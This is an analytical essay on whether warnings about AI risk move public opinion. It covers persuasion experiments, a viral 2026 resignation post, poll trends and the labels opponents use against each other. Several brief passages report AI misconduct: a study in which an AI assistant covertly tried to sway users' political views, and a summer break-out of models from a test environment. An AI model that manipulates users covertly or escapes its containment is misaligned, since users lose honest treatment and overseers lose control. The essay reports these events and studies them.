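Political persuasion researchers have begun to measure whether persuasion leads people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, then gave them the chance to sign real petitions or donate real money. In two experiments, with 8,000 and 9,950 people, they found that a conversation could lead people to act. The result may not apply to ordinary campaign messages, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections and an article or video can't. But a campaign could test its messages the same way, by showing people a message about either jobs or extinction, chosen at random, and counting how many sign a petition.

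Effects may also be much larger in a survey than in daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly tried to influence people's views during everyday use. The researchers also ran the usual kind of test with 1,406 people, a single open conversation about a universal basic income inside a survey. That conversation moved opinion by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The researchers estimated that the hidden persuasion would shift a vote by about one percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

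The two treatments differed in more than their setting. One was open and stuck to a single subject, while the other was hidden among everything else people used the assistant for. The result therefore doesn't justify dividing every survey figure by ten. Still, someone who comes across a warning about AI among unrelated content is more like the second group than the first.

### Where the studies agree

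Warnings make people more worried about AI, at least for a few minutes. University researchers, campaigners and political consultants have all found this in studies with and without control groups. The effect is usually modest, and the study of Soares's audience suggests it shrinks as people become familiar with the subject.

This is consistent with extinction's last place in the ranking, because a message can come last of six and still change minds. The ranking is a reason for a campaign with one advertisement to make it about jobs or children, but it isn't evidence that talking about extinction is useless or harmful.

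The studies also suggest that messages about concrete harm are more effective. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, single victims raised concern slightly more than statistics did, and a real break-out apparently persuaded people whom famous executives had not. Each result is weak, but for a different reason, so together they deserve more confidence than any one alone. A message's subject also seems to matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs.

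The studies provide little evidence about which messages lead people to act. None compared a message about jobs with one about extinction by counting petitions signed, donations made or calls to legislators. It is reasonable to guess that messages about jobs and children would mobilise more people, but this guess is based on people's predictions about themselves.

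## Do stories move public opinion, or do events?

Outside an experiment, people may come across a warning, an accident and a higher electricity bill in the same week, so it is hard to tell which one changed their minds. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a useful case because other insiders had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, posted seven tweets accusing both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

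### How many people saw it

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

Lichtenberg's magazine used generative AI to research the article, so the figures need checking. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported 169 million views by 13 September and said this was 28 times Leike's total, which implies about 6 million for Leike. The two accounts agree, but both probably relied on the same public counter on X. Sharma's figure is the roughest of the three because it covers only the first 48 hours.

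X can add a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person may account for several views. None of these numbers is a count of people, though Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts". Even so, a gap of 28 to 1 is too large to be explained by how X counts views.

### Why this warning and not the others

Lichtenberg overstates the likeness between Leike's post and Coxon's by describing them as nearly identical. Leike's most quoted line was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but he meant several crises. Coxon told readers that two named companies were risking readers' lives. Geoffrey Hinton had been as blunt as Coxon after he left Google in 2023, when he put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so bluntness can't be the whole explanation.

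Coxon's colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These replies made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and they gave journalists a second story within a day. An executive had partly agreed with a critic before, when Sam Altman replied to Leike in 2024 that he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

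Speaking out also seems to have cost Coxon money. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. But the timing also fits a short tenure. Tenbarge (2026), a critic, observed in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for only a few weeks or months.

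There had also been a real accident that summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. It probably prepared insiders and journalists more than the public, since most participants in the summer's dial tests had never heard of it.

Opposition to data centres had reached far more people. According to Lichtenberg, three polling organisations found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to a majority against them. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

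Whether a majority opposed AI data centres in early spring depends on the question asked. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a March poll in which 65% opposed one in their community, most often because of electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a poll from about the same time that let people answer "neutral". In that poll, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Opponents far outnumbered supporters in both polls, and people already angry with an industry are likely to share a post that accuses it.

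The open letter that AI companies' employees signed in July 2026 helps test these explanations. It came after the break-out, when opposition to data centres was already high, yet Lichtenberg found that it produced a much weaker political response. So insider support, a real accident and a hostile public were not enough to produce the same response. The letter asked for government tools to pace development, which is hard to summarise to a friend. Coxon's thread had one person, a sacrifice, a villain and a threat to the reader, so the form of the story probably mattered.

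Luck probably mattered too. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download them. The experiment split many of them into eight separate groups, and people in each group could see what its own members had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs rarely failed completely. If X's algorithm or a few large accounts happened to pick up Coxon's thread early, that could explain a good part of its lead over Sharma's.

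### Availability cascades

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how public fear of a danger can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so each mention makes the next reader more likely to think the danger is real and to mention it too. Some people also join in because they don't want to look ignorant or callous.

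A simple model shows how little information a large number of endorsements can carry. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a warning is true, and such hunches are right two times in three. People announce their verdicts in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. If the first two say "true", a third person whose own hunch is "false" should still say "true", because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million endorsements contain no more information than the first two, and the first two people are both wrong one time in nine.

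In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, a cascade can spread a true warning just as well as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said. Hubinger and Benton's agreement is stronger evidence than a million reposts because they had seen the company from the inside, though colleagues who discuss the same arguments every day are not fully independent witnesses.

### What politicians did

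Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had pushed in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. A week later the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

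Almost none of these proposals began with Coxon. ControlAI, for example, had drafted Alex Sobel's British bill. Political scientists often argue that a dramatic event gives politicians a reason to take up remedies that campaigners already have ready, and what happened in September fits that pattern. It also shows that such events have limited influence, since President Trump called the concerns a hoax and Vice President Vance rejected a slowdown. Cruz could make his remark without giving anything up or changing his mind about regulation.

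### Polls before and after September

Very few pollsters asked the same question before and after September. The closest to a proper test is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post. It repeats a question from the pollster's March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The other rows in the table show longer trends from that March survey, Gallup (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

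| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 37%, April 2025 | 47%, March 2026 |
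| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |

The biggest warning yet seems not to have changed the answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm. But if the September poll sampled about as many people as the March poll's 1,397, chance alone could move the figure by nearly four points, enough to hide a small rise. The question is also about daily life, and someone who had just begun to fear extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work.

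The trends in the table suggest that much of the shift against AI came earlier. Gallup's figure had only returned to about its 2023 level of 40%, but among adults under 30 it had risen from 30% in 2023 to 47%. In August, before Coxon posted anything, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and that young adults were increasingly worried, notably about jobs. In May, 71% had already told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast.

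Some polls do suggest that concern rose in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. These polls need not contradict Quinnipiac's, because people can become more worried about AI without changing their overall opinion of it.

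Comparing answers to different questions can easily produce a much bigger rise. In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, headlines reported that 63% feared it could, but people can see a risk without thinking the outcome is likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to cover the same September poll, uses the phrase "moderate risk". The 2025 survey also had a 63% figure, as SmarterArticles notes, for the share who thought AI would probably escape human control. In a poll from May and June 2026, only 27% of voters called extinction likely.

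Support for regulation was so high beforehand that it had little room to grow. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Neither result can be attributed to Coxon, because neither has an earlier figure for the same question.

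The polls also can't establish whether any change lasted, because most of those about the warnings came within three weeks of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to find out. In June and July, for its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), it re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 people it had interviewed in the spring. Another round with the same people would show who changed their minds after September and whether they changed back.

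### Worry without priority

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters. While 27% thought AI would probably cause extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who expected it and did name AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. That is close to the 6% among all voters, so expecting extinction hardly affected whether people considered AI a top issue.

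September doesn't seem to have changed this much. In early October, inflation reached a new high as Americans' top issue, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of the month, the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). AI's share could have doubled from 6% and still been far below the top issues.

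People can hold strong views about AI even when they rank it low among their concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports one poll in which living costs came well ahead of AI and another in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. The next day voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well tell a pollster that their main concern is the cost of living. Rising bills and building sites probably did more to turn people against the industry than any warning about extinction, and the ballot measures gave them something specific to vote against.

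### *The Day After* and *The AI Doc*

Campaigners who hope that one powerful story will transform public opinion often cite *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed the public just before and after the broadcast and found that opinions on nuclear policy hardly changed. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after, found some effects, but attributed them partly to the news coverage surrounding the film.

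The effect may have been small partly because the public was already worried. About 70% of Americans had been telling pollsters they favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, and a huge crowd had marched for one in New York in 1982. A film can't easily persuade people of what they already think, and Coxon faced much the same problem.

*The Day After* may have mattered more through its effect on one viewer, President Reagan. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to scrap a whole class of missiles. The diary is good evidence of his mood, but poor evidence for the link that the film's admirers draw to the treaty. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, and by the time he signed, the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted a deal.

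The nearest equivalent for AI is *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that reached American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks pessimists and optimists, including heads of AI companies, what sort of world his child will live in. Nobody seems to have published a study of the film's effect on viewers' opinions. Comparing polls from before and after its release would mislead, because opinion on data centres was shifting in the same weeks. Surveying people as they left the cinema would have the same weakness as the Harvard survey, because those people had chosen to come. Researchers could instead give free tickets to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and question everyone a month later.

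### Why AI had not split voters

Political parties were slow to tell stories about AI, which is odd if stories can move opinion. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, investigated why with a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read one of three versions of a short statement by an invented politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

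The politicians' statements moved opinion in the expected directions. The pessimistic one raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for intervention was already high without a statement, at 64% in the control group.

People could also sign a real petition on Change.org, and those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to do so. The drop was less clear among those who had read the pessimistic statement, which is the kind an AI critic would use, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this result. Across the experiment, nearly 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

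The statements also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who had started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on those who had started out negative. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain the parties' silence, because a party usually wants an issue that motivates its own supporters and sets them against the other side. But the experiment tested economic stories, not stories about extinction, and it used a single statement with no reply from an opponent. Years of argument between parties about AI might well divide people.

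Democrats and Republicans still agreed a good deal in early 2026. The spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But worry about extinction, which was about equal among liberals and conservatives in 2023, was 17 points higher among liberals by 2026. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious.

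Liberals and conservatives lived through the same accidents, layoffs and resignations, so events alone don't explain why only liberals became more worried. They may have heard different stories about those events, especially once a Republican president called the warnings a hoax. Or the stories may matter less than who is in charge, since people tend to worry more about a danger when they distrust the government that has to handle it. If distrust is the reason, conservatives should become more worried under the next Democratic president.

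## How labels are used against opponents

People who hear a warning about AI often also hear a label for the person who gave it. Opponents call someone who fears human extinction a "doomer" and someone who wants slower development a "decel". People impressed by AI's abilities call its sceptics "denialists". Delegitimising labels like these dismiss people for their supposed character, motive or group instead of answering what they say.

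### How a name replaces an argument

Suppose a researcher says that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. A critic can ask why the chance isn't 1%, and the discussion might change somebody's mind, perhaps the researcher's. If the critic calls her a doomer instead, her estimate becomes part of her identity, and changing her mind would mean leaving a group, which is harder than revising a number.

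The label "doomer" groups together people who disagree with each other. Some people who worry about AI reserve it for those who think catastrophe is very likely, while others apply it to anyone who thinks the risk is worth worrying about. It can therefore cover both Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence, and Amodei, whose company builds some of the most advanced AI and who has warned against "doomerism". A critic who finds a flaw in Yudkowsky's argument may then seem to have refuted Amodei's too.

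Once people have labeled their opponents as a group, they ask about the group's motives. Accusers have suggested money (as in Sacks's charge that Anthropic spreads fear to capture its regulators), a religious craving for the apocalypse, and hatred of progress. Such claims are hard to disprove because the accused would deny them whether or not they were true.

A group that seems to have influence and bad motives looks dangerous, and stopping it then seems more important than answering its arguments. The investor Peter Thiel used an extreme label of this kind in a 2025 lecture, when he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky as an example. People who say "anti-tech extremist" imply that their opponents are dangerous without first arguing that they have influence or bad motives.

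Most labels don't go that far, and some people use them without hostility. Garrison Lovely, who takes the risk seriously, called his article about worried scientists *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

### Labels from every side

| Label | Who used it, and when | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Luddite | The think tank ITIF, which gave its annual "Luddite Award" to AI "alarmists" in January 2016 | Scientists and executives who warned about AI, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk |
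| Decel | Effective accelerationists, from about 2023 | Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly |
| AI risk denier | People who fear extinction, from about 2023 | People who dismiss that fear |
| The "enemy" | Marc Andreessen, October 2023 | Supporters of tech ethics, sustainability, risk management and much else |
| TESCREAL | Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, 2023 | Seven overlapping movements in Silicon Valley |
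| AI safety industrial complex | Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser, 2025 | Groups that campaign and do research on AI safety |
| Doomer industrial complex | David Sacks, 2025 | The same groups and their donors |
| AI denialist | The technologist Louis Rosenberg, late 2025 | People who call AI a bubble or its output "slop" |

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Many historians think they objected less to the machines than to employers who used them to cut wages. Some of today's critics have therefore proudly adopted the name, including Brian Merchant, who wrote a book defending the Luddites. Few people have done the same with "decel". Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, complains that in parts of Silicon Valley "safety" has become "a dirty word", and that anyone who doesn't want to accelerate is dismissed as a decel, "usually with a smirk".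 Ralston used to run Y Combinator, so he is hardly hostile to start-ups, but he now invests in AI safety companies and has an interest in making safety respectable.

Calling someone a "denier" recalls climate and Holocaust denial, and so suggests that the evidence against them is overwhelming. The label is fair for someone who still insists that AI can't write useful software, but much less fair for someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction, because no comparable evidence exists for that claim.

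Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but he also labels the people who hold those ideas. His list of enemies puts existential risk beside sustainability, social responsibility and risk management, so it groups people who have little in common, such as a bank's risk manager and someone who expects the world to end. He also traces many of the ideas to communism and describes the experts who hold them as know-it-alls.

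### The case for using labels

Campaigners against dangerous AI spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so writers need a name for them, but the campaigners have never settled on one. "AI safety" also covers work on biased or unreliable software, and Yudkowsky's alternative, "AI notkilleveryoneism", didn't catch on. "AI pessimist" would include Emily Bender, who is gloomy about AI for different reasons and is dismissive of extinction warnings. Some writers admit that "doomer" is rude but say they have found no other term that is both short and accurate.

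A label can also describe a real connection. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that two communities shape the discussion of AI risk and that journalists should say so. One is the rationalist community, which Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), many effective altruists have renounced the name since the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of the movement's largest donors. That makes it harder for journalists to report the connection without seeming to make an accusation.

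Readers benefit from knowing when the experts in an article belong to the same community, because agreement among five members is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, applies this argument to the warnings from Anthropic's staff. He accepts that they believe what they say but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it, because "practically the entire AI safety community" is also rationalist. His point about independence is sound, but his description leaves out many people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject after decades in university research.

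### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced this acronym in 2023 and published a paper on it in April 2024. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon
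- rationalism and effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents her paper with Torres as an explanation of why companies want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace that goal to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", and that this movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

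Some of the links are well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky both call themselves transhumanists, and both wrote to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. The movements also have financial ties to the laboratories. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. So people who feared AGI helped fund the companies that are trying to build it.

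The most thorough reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that people who disagree fiercely about AI often share unusual assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, yet both expect a very strange future and want minds descended from ours to spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting.

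Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the label implies he is their ally. If the beliefs were unrelated and 60% of a community held each one, only about 3% would hold all seven. The beliefs are related, so the real share would be higher, but nobody seems to have measured it. Globaia, which turned the paper into a set of simplified definitions, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all the views described. Critics tend to leave out that caveat when they call a particular person a "TESCREAList".

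The claim about prejudice rests partly on intellectual ancestry, which is weak evidence. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics and were all eugenicists, but a doctor who calculates a correlation today isn't practising eugenics. Direct evidence about individuals is better, such as the racist email that Bostrom wrote to the extropians' list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. That email is evidence about Bostrom, but showing that such attitudes are widespread among people who build AGI would require surveying them and comparing them with other engineers.

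A company that talks about safety might well want to escape scrutiny, but the talk alone doesn't show this, so it is worth checking company by company. That motive can't explain all talk about safety, because Yudkowsky also talks about safety and wants governments to shut down the companies' most advanced work.

Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous because of where its logic might lead. They ask what would be "off the table" if the goal were to protect a paradise with trillions of inhabitants. Brennan answers that philosophers constantly discuss repugnant thought experiments without acting on them, and that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on theirs. Bankman-Fried's enormous fraud complicates this reply. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. Both points are fair, but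 Bankman-Fried had also publicly defended staking everything on gambles with a favourable average outcome, which is the kind of reasoning that worries Torres.

Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Brennan thinks the two disagree mostly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Someone who knew them only through the acronym would not guess how much they have in common.

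### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks adapted his phrase from President Eisenhower, who warned in 1961 of the influence of a "military-industrial complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a November 2025 post in which Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. She traces much of the groups' money to a few donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She estimates that these donors have given more than $1 billion in total.

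Nobody seriously disputes that this network exists. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which criticises the extinction warning on very different grounds, says Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat the field as an ordinary subject for scholars of philanthropy. The donors' influence in government is also documented. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices, under a headline saying a "billionaire-backed network" had taken over Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) shows how the description can become more hostile as others repeat it, since "infiltrates" suggests spying.

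It is less clear whether the groups act together. Weiss-Blatt says they are a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the landscape was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. The groups on her map share language, but that doesn't establish that they coordinate. Open Philanthropy also funds research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be odd if it were the centre of an anti-AI plot. If its $336 million is part of Weiss-Blatt's billion, about a third of the supposed "propaganda money" paid for research.

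As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's donations, so other rich democracies would be a better comparison. The figures match an Ipsos survey that included some, where the share was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Canadians may read the same articles as Americans, but it is hard to see how a few American donors could have made the Dutch more suspicious of AI than Americans are.

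Adelstein also points out that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". People worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, so if the donors paid for a campaign to frighten them about extinction, it had little effect.

The one solid fact behind the claim about motive is that Moskovitz and Tallinn had a financial interest in Anthropic, and readers of work they fund ought to know this. That interest could explain support for a law that suits Anthropic better than its rivals, but it can't easily explain a campaign to make the public distrust AI, since Anthropic sells AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation wanted to manage the risks and "realize the huge potential upsides".

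Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to those companies are worried too. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. Alexander belongs to the rationalist community and helped write *AI 2027*, but anyone can check both claims.

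Sacks's financial conflicts of interest look at least as serious as his opponents'. Gizmodo (2025) reported a New York Times finding that he had more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while in charge of government policy on both. He has since started an AI super PAC. According to the Revolving Door Project, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until a month before he joined Trump's team. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of the campaign against AI's critics that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, but concedes that many well-funded groups spread warnings about AI and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". None of this makes Sacks wrong, but his self-interest is as much a reason for skepticism as the donors' is.

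The label became harder to defend in spring 2026, when the administration began to discuss reviewing new models before release, a policy its officials had mocked under President Biden. The discussions began after Anthropic's model Mythos proved very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* remarked that the complex "now includes a growing number of federal agencies". The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the officials' change of course is a matter of record, and Moskovitz's money doesn't explain it, since he doesn't fund agencies such as the National Security Agency.

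Gebru, Torres and Sacks largely describe the same network of donors and thinkers. Gebru and Torres say that the network's ideas drive the race to build AGI, while Sacks says its money is holding AI back. Each description fits only some members, because the network includes both early backers of Anthropic and people who want Anthropic shut down.

### Telling criticism from labelling

A reader can test an attack by replacing the label with what the person said or did. The attack was criticism if the new sentence still gives a reason to doubt the person's claim, and only a label if it doesn't.

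Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate control over it. A supporter of the movement can examine those decisions and agree or disagree, regardless of what the movement's members are like.

A worse case is Weiss-Blatt (2026), who objects in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the documentary puts the "pioneering computer scientist" Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, and the fanfic is no reason to doubt his views on AI. Weiss-Blatt could have written that he has no degree and has never built a leading AI system, which would be relevant to how far viewers should defer to him. Even that wouldn't refute his conclusion, since Hinton has strong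 credentials and is also worried.

Criticism of funding usually gives readers something to check. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* reports that Tarbell, a nonprofit partly funded by Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and other outlets. This is useful to know, but the newsletter also calls the arrangement a "fear factory". To justify that label, it would have to show that these reporters write about AI differently from colleagues on the same beat whom Tarbell doesn't pay.

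A speaker's character and motives matter mainly when outsiders can't check a claim, such as Coxon's account of what happened inside Anthropic. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) judges character by conduct, which is fairer than guessing at motives. He argues that advocates who really believed in catastrophe would give up some of their preferred policies to prevent it. This is a reasonable test of sincerity if the critic allows that an advocate may reject a policy because she thinks it wouldn't work. An advocate who fails the test may be a hypocrite, but her hypocrisy wouldn't change how risky AI is.

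### What labels do

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how "doomer", "decel" or "TESCREAL" affect listeners, so the evidence comes from labels used in other subjects. In two experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Michael Wood found no evidence that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less, though many people assume it does. In one, 150 people rated a list of claims as no less likely when Wood called them conspiracy theories than when he called them ideas. In the other, 802 people read an invented news article about a political scandal, and calling the claims a "conspiracy theory" instead of "corruption allegations" made no difference.

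Names for people may work differently from names for claims. In a 2013 study of environmentalism and feminism, Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people associated typical activists with eccentricity and militancy. Participants were less willing to adopt greener habits when the activist urging them to do so fitted that stereotype. This supports the worry that a campaigner who comes across as a doomer will persuade fewer people. But the participants read a description of the activist, and a one-word label may have much less effect. A direct test would give people the same article about AI risk, describe the speaker as "an AI researcher" to half of them and "an AI doomer" to the other half, and then ask what they thought of both the argument and the speaker.

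There is more evidence of how labels affect the people who are given them or fear being given them. Effective altruists have dropped their name. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That change also had political causes, since the commerce secretary accused the old regime of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

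Suspicion of a hidden network can also lead to legal action. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. The company said it wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group that was not subpoenaed, thought OpenAI had convinced itself that its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Musk. He pointed out that much of the safety community is quite critical of Musk's own AI company. He believed the subpoenas were meant "to silence critics, to intimidate them". OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

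### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

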